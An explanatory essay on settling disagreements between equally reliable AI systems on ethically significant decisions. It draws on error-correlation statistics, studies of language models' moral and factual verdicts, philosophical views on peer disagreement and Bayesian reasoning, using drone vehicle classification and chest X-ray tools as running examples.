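# How to settle disagreement between equally reliable AI systems on ethically significant decisions

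## What does it mean for two AI systems to be equally reliable and to disagree?

Two AI systems disagree when they give opposite answers to the same question about the same case. They are equally reliable when they have been right equally often over many earlier cases. When equally reliable systems disagree, whoever has to act on the answer cannot rely on the usual reason for trusting one adviser over another, which is a better record. Philosophers call the human version of this problem peer disagreement. The problem matters most when the decision carries moral weight, such as which patient to treat first or whether to fire on a target.

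Suppose two systems, A and B, classify vehicles in drone footage as military or non-military. In tests, each was right 90% of the time. They then classify the same vehicle differently, A as military and B as non-military, and an officer has to decide what to do.

A system's verdict is its answer to a yes-or-no question like this one. Testers score verdicts against the correct answer, called the ground truth, and a system's reliability is how often its verdicts match the ground truth. A false alarm is a yes when the truth is no (a civilian vehicle taken for a military one), and a miss is a no when the truth is yes. A said yes and B said no about this vehicle, so exactly one of them is wrong, and the error is either a false alarm by A or a miss by B.

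### Equal scores can hide different errors

Two systems can both score 90% and tend to err in different ways. Suppose system A catches 95% of military vehicles and correctly clears 85% of civilian ones, while system B manages 90% of each. On a test of 1,000 vehicles, half of them military, A misses 25 and raises 75 false alarms, while B misses 50 and raises 50, so both make 100 errors. On a road where only one vehicle in ten is military, A misses 5 out of 1,000 vehicles and raises 135 false alarms, so its accuracy falls to 86%, while B's stays at 90%. Two systems that are equally reliable on one mix of cases can therefore stop being so when the mix changes, even if the systems stay the same.

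*Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared two commercial tools on 1,707 chest X-rays, using CT scans of the same patients to establish the correct answers. Both tools were 85% accurate at detecting pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. Vendor A's tool made 270 errors in 1,804 judgments (195 false alarms and 75 misses), and vendor B's made 271 (85 false alarms and 186 misses). Doctors who fear overlooking fluid would pick vendor A's tool, and doctors who want to spare healthy patients a needless scan would pick vendor B's. Calling the tools equally reliable because their accuracy is the same assumes that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, which hardly anybody believes about a treatment or an attack.

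### How often equally reliable systems conflict

If systems A and B each have accuracy p and their errors are independent, A is right and B is wrong in a share p(1 − p) of cases, and B is right and A is wrong in the same share. They therefore give opposite verdicts in 2p(1 − p) of cases, which is 18% when p is 0.9.

Systems that learned from similar data tend to fail on the same cases, and this makes conflict rarer. Error correlation, written r, measures the tendency: it is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they coincide. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, gave a way to compute it from test results, under the name of error consistency. They start from the agreement that two independent systems would reach by luck, which for equal accuracies is p² + (1 − p)². They subtract this from the agreement actually observed, and divide by the most that the difference could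 have been, 1 − p² − (1 − p)², which simplifies to 2p(1 − p). Rearranging for the cases in which the systems do not agree gives

disagreement rate = 2p(1 − p)(1 − r)

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that when two systems are equally accurate, r equals the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed overlap. With r = 0.4, it is as if B copied A's verdict in 40% of cases and worked independently in the rest. The copied cases produce no conflicts, and the remaining 60% produce them at the independent rate of 18%, so the systems conflict in 10.8% of all cases.

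For two systems that are each right 90% of the time, the possible outcomes divide as follows:

| Error correlation | Opposite verdicts | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 81% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 10.8% | 84.6% | 4.6% |
| 0.8 | 3.6% | 88.2% | 8.2% |

As r rises, the systems disagree less but their accuracy stays the same, so some of their disagreements become shared errors (last column), which nobody notices. A high rate of agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems that two systems work similarly. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that two independent observers, each 95% accurate, agree 90.5% of the time.

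Independence is a poor assumption for current systems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models often choose the same wrong answer, and that pairs of more accurate models do so more often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between three language models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Those are errors in probabilities rather than in yes-or-no verdicts, so the figures can't be used directly in the formula, but they suggest that the lower rows of the table are more realistic than the top one. Estimating r for a particular pair also requires many shared test cases. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, 400 cases still left a margin of uncertainty about 0.2 wide.

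### Equally likely to be right, and equally likely to be right in a conflict

Two people or AI systems are epistemic peers if they are judged equally likely to be right about a question before either answer is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) distinguishes likelihood peers, who are equally likely to answer the question correctly, from conditional peers, who are equally likely to be right given that they disagree.

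Someone who is very confident that global warming is happening might think that Taylor, who knows the same basic facts, is equally likely to judge the matter correctly, yet be over 95% confident that Taylor would be the one in error if Taylor turned out to deny it. Taylor is then a likelihood peer but not a conditional peer. Janice and Danny, two students with the same grades in mathematics, are peers in both senses. When their homework answers have differed, Janice has been right 40% of the time, Danny 40%, and neither of them 20%, so a new disagreement gives Danny no reason to favor his own answer.

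In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) uses the word "peer" for an adviser who one thinks is as likely as oneself to be mistaken, given that the two disagree. Elga argues that it would be odd to count an adviser as a peer on a question, however intelligent and well informed she may be, if one thinks she would probably be wrong in any dispute about it.

If two AI systems, A and B, have exactly the same score on the same test cases, then they were right equally often over all their disagreements taken together. This is because the cases that both got right add the same number to each score, so the number of cases that only A got right must equal the number that only B got right.

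Real systems' scores are only nearly equal, and when two systems rarely disagree, a small difference in overall accuracy can mean a very lopsided record in the cases where they do. Imagine one system with 99.0% accuracy and another with 98.1%, which disagree on 1% of cases. The gap of 0.9 points has to come entirely from that 1%, so the more accurate system must have been right in 95% of the disagreements, even though most buyers would call the overall scores a tie. The officer choosing between their answers needs to know their record in such cases.

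Two systems that are equally reliable overall may not be equally reliable on the case at hand. Elga gives the example of a friend who judges as well as you do in general but can't think straight in hot weather. If the two of you disagree on a hot day, you should go by how reliable you thought your friend was in the heat, not by the overall average. The accuracy of the X-ray tools also depended on the type of film. On standard films, vendor B's tool was more accurate for pleural effusion, at 89.6% against 86.8%. On films from portable machines, which staff use at the bedside, vendor A's tool was more accurate, at 78.0% against 66.8%. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues treated this comparison as exploratory, but a gap of 11 points is hard to dismiss. A doctor in intensive care who knew only the pooled figure of 85% would wrongly assume that the two tools were equally accurate on bedside films.

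### Disagreeing about what to believe and about what to do

The officer faces two questions: whether the vehicle is military and whether to attack it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates disagreements over belief from disagreements over action because they leave different options open. A person can believe a claim, disbelieve it, or suspend judgment, but can only take an action or not take it.

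In its example, a doctor named Laksha must choose between surgery and continued medication for a patient. Her colleagues disagree, and all of them admit that it is a close call. Laksha should probably suspend judgment on which treatment is better. But the patient goes without surgery while she looks further into the case, so suspending judgment on whether to act has much the same effect as not acting.

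The officer can likewise leave open whether the vehicle is military while the evidence is balanced, but nobody fires in the meantime. That is the right outcome if the vehicle is an ambulance, but if it is a rocket launcher on its way to a firing position, it will get there. Not firing is one of the two options and can also cause harm, and it is what happens unless someone decides to fire.

Rewording "attack or not?" as "is it true that we should attack?" turns a dispute about action into one about belief. This is how a system can return a verdict on an action, such as "this attack is permissible." We must still choose whether to attack. And because the reworded question is about what we should do, A and B can agree about everything in the footage and still give opposite verdicts.

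### What the systems disagree about

The simplest conflicts are about facts. One of the patients in the X-ray study had a known cancer. Vendor A's tool marked a nodule behind the heart and vendor B's did not. The CT scan showed a nodule in the lower left lung, so vendor B's tool had missed it. Both tools had the same image and the same question, and a more detailed scan resolved their disagreement.

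Examining a case more closely does not settle a disagreement between systems that define the same term differently. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction of the body to infection. No test can confirm it (*Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance*), so doctors rely on definitions, of which there are several. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three established ones to the same 198,494 hospital encounters. A definition common in research counted 5,832 of them as sepsis, one for public health surveillance 3,881, and one based on US hospital quality reporting 2,366. Two systems that applied the research and quality-reporting definitions without error would therefore contradict each other on at least 3,466 encounters. Systems could disagree in the same way about whether a civilian pick-up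 that carries ammunition for an army is a "military vehicle". It is one if the term refers to use, but not if it refers to make and ownership.

AI systems can also disagree about values. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 50 clinical dilemmas, ten times each. In one psychiatric emergency, the doctor must decide whether to hold a patient involuntarily, which would protect the patient from harm but override the patient's wishes. Although all the models read the same notes, they split sharply, as did a panel of 25 physicians.

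Chance does not explain such splits well. Eleven of the 12 models gave ten identical answers in at least half of the dilemmas. In further tests on three models, rewording the notes changed fewer than 9% of decisions, while reversing their ethical content changed 23%. Exactly which values drive each model remains uncertain, because when other physicians relabeled the values that each option served, the full ranking of four values stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) describes a similar pattern in 11 models, which all favored justice over other principles but diverged where helping the patient conflicted with avoiding harm.

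Survey researchers and linguists have long dealt with people labeling the same text differently, and they divide the causes in a slightly different way. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts them into the data, the task and the annotator. The first two correspond roughly to facts and questions, but the annotator category combines preferences with errors. Someone who must act on the answer needs to separate these, because evidence can correct an error but is much less likely to change a preference.

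The officer cannot tell from a bare yes and no which sort of conflict this is. It helps to ask whether a sharper image would end it, or an agreed definition of "military", or neither. Comparing many systems also helps. According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models disagree with one another much more on texts that also divide human readers, which points to ambiguity in the text or the instructions more than to a fault in one model. Asking one system the same question repeatedly is less useful. Chandak and colleagues found almost no relation between how much a model's answers varied and how far physicians disagreed about the case, so A may answer yes ten times out of ten to a question on which doctors, or officers, are evenly split.

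## How often do equally accurate AI systems contradict each other?

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models can fit the same data almost equally well while explaining it differently. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) gave the name predictive multiplicity to a related problem, in which equally accurate models make opposite predictions about the same person.

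Their simplest example has 100 data points in four groups of 25, and four models. Each model is wrong about a different group, so all four are 75% accurate. Any two of them give opposite answers on 50 points, and the four never all agree.

Marx and colleagues also proved that two models answering a yes-or-no question can't conflict more often than the sum of their error rates, because they conflict only where one of them is wrong. Two systems that are each right 90% of the time can therefore conflict in at most 20% of cases. They reach 20% only if they never fail on the same case. If their errors were independent, the expected rate would be 18%.

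Marx and colleagues tested this with data on whether criminal defendants reoffended. They took the most accurate simple (linear) model and searched for another model, at most 1% less accurate, that contradicted it as often as possible. The two gave opposite predictions for over 17% of the defendants. For 44% of defendants, at least one model within that margin would have reversed the first model's prediction. These figures are worst cases, and a developer who trained two models without looking for conflict would probably find less.

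Ordinary choices during development can produce equally accurate models that disagree. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) list the input features, the training examples, the type of model and even the random numbers from which training starts. They ask why an applicant should accept one model's refusal of a loan if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. The applicant usually never learns about the other model, but someone who runs both systems side by side does and has to give the applicant an answer.

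Better models don't reliably remove the problem. Higher accuracy lowers the maximum possible rate of conflict, but the actual rate can still rise. Black and colleagues argue that a more complex model draws a more intricate boundary between yes and no, so more people fall close enough to it for a small change in training to reverse their result. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), by contrast, reports that in medical tasks higher-capacity models conflicted less because they were more accurate, but that individual patients still received conflicting predictions from models whose overall performance was statistically indistinguishable.

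### Language models on factual questions

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) measured how often pairs of large language models chose different answers on two standard tests. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines, and GPQA has 448 expert-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Models with comparable accuracy differed on 16–66% of MMLU-Pro questions. Among the top models, those with accuracy above 60%, the range was 16–38% on MMLU-Pro and 17–32% on GPQA.

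These figures may include multiple-choice questions on which the two models gave different wrong answers. The MMLU-Pro answers also date from 2024, and the models are older than the paper. Newer models that each got 90% of the same questions right could disagree on at most 20% of them.

Even a small remaining difference between systems can matter if it is concentrated among particular people. Yang and Wang simulated two systems that read patients' records for bad reactions to a new antibiotic, each about 94% accurate. One missed reactions mostly among patients on the new drug, and the other mostly among patients on the older drug. On the scale they used, the new drug's true effect on reactions was 1.0. The first system's readings gave an estimate of 0.37, making the drug look safer than it was, and the second's gave 1.43.

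A more recent test used stronger models and messier questions. In July 2026 the fact-checking company Lenz gave 1,000 claims from its users to five leading models, all of which could search the web. Each model rated each claim as true, mostly true, mixed, mostly false or false. According to Lenz Research's *Beyond Benchmarks*, all five gave the same rating on only 37% of the 997 claims with usable answers. On another 40%, the ratings differed by a single step, such as true against mostly true. On the remaining 23%, at least two models were two or more steps apart. These included 34 claims that one model rated true and another false. One was "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world", whose truth may depend on what counts as illegal.

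As a fact-checking company, Lenz has an interest in showing that a single chatbot is not enough, although it did publish the verdicts on every claim. The bigger weakness is that nobody established the correct answers, so the test shows how often leading models conflict on such claims but not whether they are equally accurate. Lenz also asked each model only once per claim, so some of the conflicts may be chance variation.

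A single model's confidence was little help in spotting the contested claims. The models rated their confidence 9 or 10 out of 10 on 76% of their answers, so a user who consulted only one would usually see a confident answer. The lowest rating among the five models was more informative. When at least one model rated its confidence 6 or lower, verdicts were two or more steps apart on 54% of claims, compared with 3% when all five gave 9 or 10. But a user would have to ask all five models to find the lowest rating, and their verdicts would already show the disagreement.

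### Moral verdicts

Whether AI systems can be equally accurate about right and wrong is a separate problem, since moral questions often lack an agreed ground truth. Researchers can still count how often the verdicts conflict. Many of them report Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by luck:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Suppose two systems give opposite verdicts on 10% of cases. If each calls half of all acts permissible, chance would produce 50% disagreement, and alpha is 0.8. If each calls 90% of acts permissible, chance would produce only 18% disagreement, and alpha drops to about 0.44. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it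 is between 0.667 and 0.8. Alpha was 0.77 in the Lenz test, which used a version that counts wide gaps between ratings as worse than narrow ones.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models from different developers on 100 moral scenarios. Agreement between the models, measured by alpha, was 0.78 overall. All five gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios, including one about diverting a runaway trolley to kill one worker instead of five. On the other 21, alpha was 0.08, close to chance. The 21 included torturing a suspect to find a ticking bomb, autonomous weapons, and "harmless taboo" cases, in which people do something widely considered disgusting that hurts nobody.

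The second figure is less alarming than it sounds, because Madur chose the 21 scenarios for the models' disagreement on them. Five models form ten pairs, of which six agree when the vote is 4–1 and four agree when it is 3–2. The reported average of 5.4 agreeing pairs implies roughly fifteen 4–1 votes and six 3–2 votes, so in most of these scenarios only one model disagreed with the other four. Over all 100 scenarios, two models gave opposite verdicts about 10% of the time on average.

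Madur then let the models reason before answering. On the disputed scenarios, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 and alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23, but the uncertainty interval for the gain in alpha included zero. Some increase in agreement was likely even without reasoning, because scenarios selected for unusually high disagreement tend to show less when tested again. After reasoning, four previously unanimous scenarios each had one dissenting model. These results are weak evidence that more reasoning increases agreement between models on hard moral questions.

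Famous dilemmas may also make models look more alike than they are, because the standard answers are probably in their training data. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 everyday conflicts that people had posted on Reddit to ask whether they were in the wrong. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or give no verdict. Pairs of models agreed on 63.4–77.3% of the conflicts, considerably less than in Madur's test, though these models were older and had five answers to choose from. Some of the differences are also minor for the person asking, since "the other party is at fault" and "no one is at fault" both clear the narrator.

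### Same verdict, different grounds

Counting verdicts can also hide disagreement. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 moral questions to people and to language models, and on many of them also asked for the reason behind the verdict, chosen from a list. The three strongest models each agreed with the majority of the human annotators on 88–89% of verdicts, and with one another on 91%.

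They agreed much less on the reasons. For everyday wrongs, annotators could choose several of ten principles, such as harm, truthfulness and keeping promises. The overlap between two annotators, meaning the number of principles both chose divided by the number at least one chose, averaged 0.69 for pairs of the strongest models, 0.42 for pairs of people, and 0.35 for a person paired with a model. The strongest models therefore agreed with one another more than people did, and people agreed with models only slightly less than with other people.

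In one question, somebody who is supposed to pay at a toll booth offers the excuse "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected it. Two of the three people called the excuse irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Now imagine that the driver had borrowed the car. Someone who thought the excuse irrelevant would reject the new one as well, but someone who objected to the theft would have no reason to. Two systems can agree throughout a test for different reasons, and then conflict on the first case where those reasons come apart. (This assumes that the stated grounds are what produced the verdict, which Machidon and colleagues do not claim.)

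### When the wording produces the verdict

Systems that lean the same way can also conflict. A person who approves of an action should answer yes to "do you approve?" and no to "do you oppose?", but language models often give the same answer to both. Huang (2026) investigated why in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas. The trials covered ten models in 23 configurations, which differed in how much reasoning Huang requested.

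A model that keeps answering "no" might favor the word itself, whichever option comes last, or rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these biases by reversing the question, swapping the order of the options, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Every configuration showed at least one of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.91 on a scale with a maximum of 1, with 0.70 toward the word "no" and 0.21 toward the last option. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased when Huang only reversed the question, but with neutral labels it showed a bias of 0.42 toward the affirmative verdict.

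These pulls had the most effect when a model was nearly undecided about a dilemma, and little effect when it leaned clearly to one side. Suppose that systems A and B both judge an attack on a vehicle barely acceptable, but B is biased toward the word "no". When asked whether the attack is permissible, A answers yes and B answers no, so the officer sees a moral disagreement that doesn't exist. The same bias can hide a real disagreement by pushing two systems with opposite leanings toward the same word.

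Other details of presentation also change verdicts. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed a trivial detail or removed a sentence, 7.5% of verdicts changed. Retelling the same conflict from another point of view changed 24.3%. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%, and moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5%. If a hospital buys two systems whose suppliers wrote different instructions, some of the conflicts between them will come from the instructions.

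### Checking whether a conflict is real

A system can also contradict itself when nothing has changed. Knowing how often each system does this helps show how much of the conflict between two systems is real. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports both rates of agreement for language models used as judges to grade other models' answers, at a setting that allows their output to vary. The same judge agreed with itself 86% of the time, and different judges agreed with one another 76% of the time. A judge therefore disagreed with itself in about 14% of cases, more than half the 24% rate between different judges.

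The moral studies found less instability:

| Study | Conflict between two systems | Instability of one system |
|---|---|---|
| Madur | about 10% of scenarios, on average | 0–7% of scenarios had mixed verdicts in three runs |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | 23–37% of conflicts, depending on the pair | 4–13% had mixed verdicts in three runs |
| *The Coin Flip Judge?* | 24% of judgments | 14% of judgments |

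*MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for German public administration, is consistent with the moral studies. Scores from different judge models varied two to four times as much as one judge's scores on repeated runs. Variation between runs of the same system explains some of the conflict between systems, occasionally much of it, but rarely all.

The officer can easily remedy this by repeating and rewording the question before treating the conflict as real. Suppose A and B have the same usual verdict on a vehicle, and each departs from it at random in 10% of runs. Single answers from A and B will then conflict 18% of the time. If the officer asks each system five times, in a fresh session each time, and takes its most frequent answer, those answers will conflict less than 2% of the time.

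Repeating the question doesn't remove a bias toward the word "no", because the bias recurs in every run. To address it, the officer should also ask whether the attack is forbidden, swap the order of the options, and have the facts retold in a different style, giving both systems identical versions. It also helps to let each system state its decision in its own words instead of answering yes or no, and have a person or another model classify the answer. When Huang tried this, two models classified 99.3% of the free-text answers identically and never classified the same answer as opposite decisions. The decisions also matched the models' numerical ratings of the two options fairly well.

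If A's verdict flips when the question is reversed, A has no settled verdict on this vehicle, and the officer should record A as undecided rather than as opposed to B. However, a rewording can accidentally change the moral question, for instance by making somebody sound more responsible, and then a changed verdict may be reasonable. Somebody therefore has to read the versions and confirm that they describe the same case.

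A verdict that passes these checks may still be wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that models were more often wrong on questions they answered inconsistently. But on the hardest questions, 52 of 61 sets of consistent answers were scored as incorrect. About 30% of those 52 were correct but worded differently, which still leaves more than half of the 61 wrong. So if A keeps calling the vehicle military and B keeps calling it civilian, the officer has ruled out a one-off error, but one system is making the same mistake every time.

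## What should a person believe when two equally reliable sources conflict?

Suppose the officer has ruled out chance and wording as causes of the disagreement, and system A still calls the vehicle military while system B calls it civilian. How confident should the officer be that it is military? Philosophers have mostly studied a slightly different case, in which a person disagrees with an equally reliable judge. They disagree about whether the original evidence still counts once both opinions are known, and whether people may favor their own judgment.

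### Giving both opinions the same weight

On the equal weight view, you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own. Elga defends this view with an example in which you and a friend judge horse races equally well. After a close finish, you think Horse A won and she thinks Horse B did. Elga argues that you should now think it 50% likely that you are right, even if you saw the finish correctly.

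Suppose you were instead entitled to be 70% confident in yourself whenever the two of you disagreed. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about 70, and you would conclude that you were a much better judge without checking the result of a single race. Elga calls this bootstrapping and considers it absurd.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, quotes an argument from the philosopher Richard Feldman. If two equally sensible and careful people review the same information and reach opposite conclusions, neither has a privileged position, so both should suspend judgment, even the one who is right. Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, notes that many recent writers accept some version of this argument but disagree about how much people should revise their beliefs.

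One worry is that the equal weight view would leave people with no convictions on any disputed subject. Elga replies that in disputes such as the one over abortion, people rarely count their opponents as peers, because they think those opponents are also wrong about many related questions.

A harder problem is that peers sometimes give ridiculous answers. You and a friend divide a restaurant bill, and you get $43 each while your friend gets $450, which is more than the whole bill. Nobody thinks you should give the two answers equal weight. Elga treats this case like that of the friend who can't think straight in hot weather. Before the meal, you would have said that if your friend's answer struck you as insane, you would be the one who was right. Kelly thinks the more direct explanation is that you can see from the bill that $450 can't be right.

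### Counting the original evidence as well

Kelly's main objection to the equal weight view is that it considers only the two opinions and ignores the evidence they were based on. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which makes some hypothesis unlikely. One of them sees this and gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.2. The other badly overestimates how strongly the evidence supports it and gives it 0.8. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5 when they learn of the disagreement, even though they still have the original evidence.

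The equal weight view can also make a shared mistake look reasonable. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.3, but two people misread it, and one arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They compare estimates and settle on 0.8. On the equal weight view, it is now reasonable for them to believe this, although neither has noticed anything that supports it.

Kelly adds that opinions count as evidence in the same way as anything else. Litmus paper turning red is evidence of acid because the two tend to go together, and a good forecaster's prediction is evidence of rain for the same reason. It would therefore be odd to count only the opinions and ignore all the other evidence.

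Kelly therefore proposes the total evidence view, on which a person should consider both the original evidence and the opinions people formed from it. Those opinions are higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well someone judged the original evidence. They matter even to a person who judged it perfectly. Kelly imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to one colleague after another, each of whom independently declares it unsound. The mathematician could not reasonably stay practically certain once the whole profession disagreed, so the first colleague's disagreement should already have made the mathematician a little less certain.

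Kelly argues that one opinion for and one against don't simply cancel out. Adding two balanced opinions increases the share of the total evidence that favors neither side, so a reasonable person moves toward 0.5 without reaching it. In the example of 0.2 and 0.8, both people should end up between 0.2 and 0.5. Kelly gives no formula for the exact number. The opinions of many independent peers can outweigh almost any evidence, but two opinions should not outweigh a large body of it.

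The obvious difficulty is telling who read the evidence correctly, since the person who misread it may feel just as sure. Kelly replies that people who get it right usually do so because they recognize what the evidence supports, and that this recognition gives them a better justification than the other person has. Kelly may be right about which of them is more reasonable, but this is much less useful as advice, because he also admits that it can be hard for people to tell whether they have recognized what the evidence supports or only think they have.

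The total evidence view at least avoids the bootstrapping argument. It doesn't allow a fixed 70% confidence in oneself, because in some disagreements the evidence will favor the friend. Kelly also thinks that disagreements can sometimes show that a person isn't a peer. If a classmate who seemed sensible in the first seminar goes on to defend one view after another with flimsy arguments, you may reasonably lower your opinion of them without waiting for an outside test.

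### Favoring one's own judgment

Enoch (2010) argues in *Not Just a Truthometer* that people can't and shouldn't treat themselves as "truthometers", devices with a certain probability of tracking the truth. Enoch considers this way of thinking the main motivation for the equal weight view.

In *When Self-Trust and Peer-Trust Collide*, Lee illustrates the argument with a chocolate mousse. Lee thinks it contains one brand of chocolate, and a friend, Solomon, thinks it contains another. They have always considered each other equally good at such judgments. But Lee can only assess Solomon's reliability by counting how often Solomon has seemed right to Lee. Solomon now seems wrong about the mousse, which gives Lee a reason to trust him a little less. On Enoch's account, that reason is that the mousse contains the first brand and Solomon believes otherwise, not that the first opinion is Lee's own.

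Lee rejects the argument. Like almost everybody, Lee knows that their own judgment is fallible, and Lee had already accepted that Solomon was no more likely to make a mistake. Lee can also see that Solomon could use the same argument to demote Lee. So the extra self-trust would be reasonable only for the rare person who didn't know they were fallible or couldn't grasp that Solomon thinks Lee is wrong. This seems right to me as a reply to a general policy of self-trust, but it leaves Enoch's starting point intact, because Lee's belief that Solomon is a peer is itself one of Lee's judgments.

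Critics have attacked the equal weight view so often that one published an "obituary" for it and another declared that there was "no hope". Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, defends it by separating four claims:

- Peers are equally well placed to have accurate beliefs about the question.
- A person's reasons for dismissing a peer must be independent of the reasoning in dispute.
- Both opinions deserve equal weight.
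- Learning about the disagreement should change the belief itself, and not only one's opinion of how well one reasoned.

The second claim faces an awkward case. Rory, a copy-editor, has a colleague who knows history as well as she does, and he announces that the Black Death never happened. If Rory has to set aside everything she knows about the plague, she seems to have no grounds for dismissing him. Justin answers that she has to set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question.

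Justin leaves the fourth claim open and concludes that if such evidence should affect our beliefs at all, the equal weight view probably follows. This open question matters less for somebody consulting two machines, because the verdicts of A and B are evidence about the vehicle, not about the officer's own reasoning.

### Two thermometers and a third party

In the longer version of the same paper, Kelly describes two people with equally reliable thermometers. One reads 68 degrees and the other 72, and each owner at first believes their own. Once they compare readings, neither has a reason to prefer a thermometer just because it is theirs. White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, asks whether people should think of their own and other people's faculties like these thermometers, as a third party would. If they should, they can't trust their own convictions over somebody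 else's without a prior reason to think they are more likely to be right. White uses probability theory to suggest that this predicament may be less bad than it seems.

The comparison fits two AI systems almost exactly, though it is controversial for people. The officer is a third party who holds neither A's verdict nor B's, and so has no opinion of their own to favor. Lee discusses a similar case, in which someone who hasn't tasted the mousse asks both friends about it. She has no reason to trust one more than the other, and Lee thinks Enoch could agree. A and B also don't owe each other a hearing before dismissing the other's view, as two colleagues might.

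An officer who watches the footage and forms a view becomes a party to the disagreement. The officer then has to decide how much to trust their own judgment relative to the machines'.

Kelly's point about the original evidence can also apply to AI systems. Kelly accepts that the thermometer owners should give their readings equal weight, but says this is because the thermometers are black boxes. Peers who have compared notes can look "under the hood" and see how each reached an answer. If the officer has only a yes from one system and a no from the other, the systems are black boxes and there is nothing else to weigh. If the officer can see the footage and it shows a red cross on the vehicle's roof, it would be foolish to ignore the cross because the systems disagree. However, looking only helps someone who can interpret what they see.

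### What two opposite verdicts do to a probability

For a third party, probability theory gives a more precise answer than any of the philosophical views. The officer starts with a prior, the probability that the vehicle is military before either system has answered. Bayes' rule then says how to update it. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

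odds after the verdicts = odds before × (chance of these verdicts if military ÷ chance of these verdicts if civilian)

Suppose systems A and B each classify 90% of military vehicles and 90% of civilian vehicles correctly, and their errors are independent. A says a vehicle is military and B says it is civilian. If the vehicle is military, the chance of this disagreement is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, because A must be right and B wrong. If it is civilian, the chance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, because A must be wrong and B right. The two chances are equal, so the probability that the vehicle is military is the same as it was before either system gave its verdict. This also holds if the errors are correlated, provided the correlation r is the same for both kinds of vehicle, because it multiplies both chances by 1 − r.

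When the two systems conflict, the probability returns to the prior, which may not be 50%. On the road where only one vehicle in ten is military, the probability that a vehicle is military is 10% after the conflict. An officer who assumed it was 50% because the systems are equally reliable would overestimate it fivefold. Across all their conflicts on this road, the two systems are right equally often. But when A classifies a vehicle as military and B classifies it as civilian, A is usually wrong, because most of the vehicles are civilian.

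Kelly thinks that balanced opinions should pull a person toward 50%, but in Kelly's example the starting probability comes from the same evidence that the peers disagree about. Their disagreement is therefore a reason to doubt that anyone has read that evidence correctly. The officer's 10% comes from a count of vehicles on the road, which neither system assessed. If the officer had based the starting estimate on the footage instead, the conflict would be a sign that the footage is hard to read, and the officer should become less sure of that estimate.

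The verdicts stop canceling when the systems make different kinds of errors. In the earlier example, A caught 95% of military vehicles and cleared 85% of civilian ones, while B managed 90% of each. With independent errors, 1,000 vehicles of each kind would produce these results:

| Verdicts | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Share that are military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say military | 855 | 15 | 98% |
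| A says military, B says civilian | 95 | 135 | 41% |
| A says civilian, B says military | 45 | 85 | 35% |
| Both say civilian | 5 | 765 | 1% |

When A classifies a vehicle as military and B classifies it as civilian, the probability that it is military falls from 50% to about 41%. When the verdicts are reversed, it falls to about 35%. Each system is right in exactly 180 of the 360 conflicts, so they are peers even in Elga's sense. Yet the civilian verdict is more likely to be right in either case, because these two systems conflict over 220 of the civilian vehicles and only 140 of the military ones, so any conflict is evidence that the vehicle is civilian.

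A conflict between identical systems can have the same effect. If both had A's profile, a conflict would lower the probability that the vehicle is military from 50% to 27%, because two systems that rarely miss a military vehicle rarely disagree about one. A conflict can also change the probability when the systems' errors are more correlated on one kind of vehicle than on the other. Suppose both systems are right 90% of the time on each kind, but their errors have a correlation of 0.8 on military vehicles and 0.4 on civilian ones. Conflicts are then three times as common among civilian vehicles, so a conflict lowers the probability from 50% to 25%.

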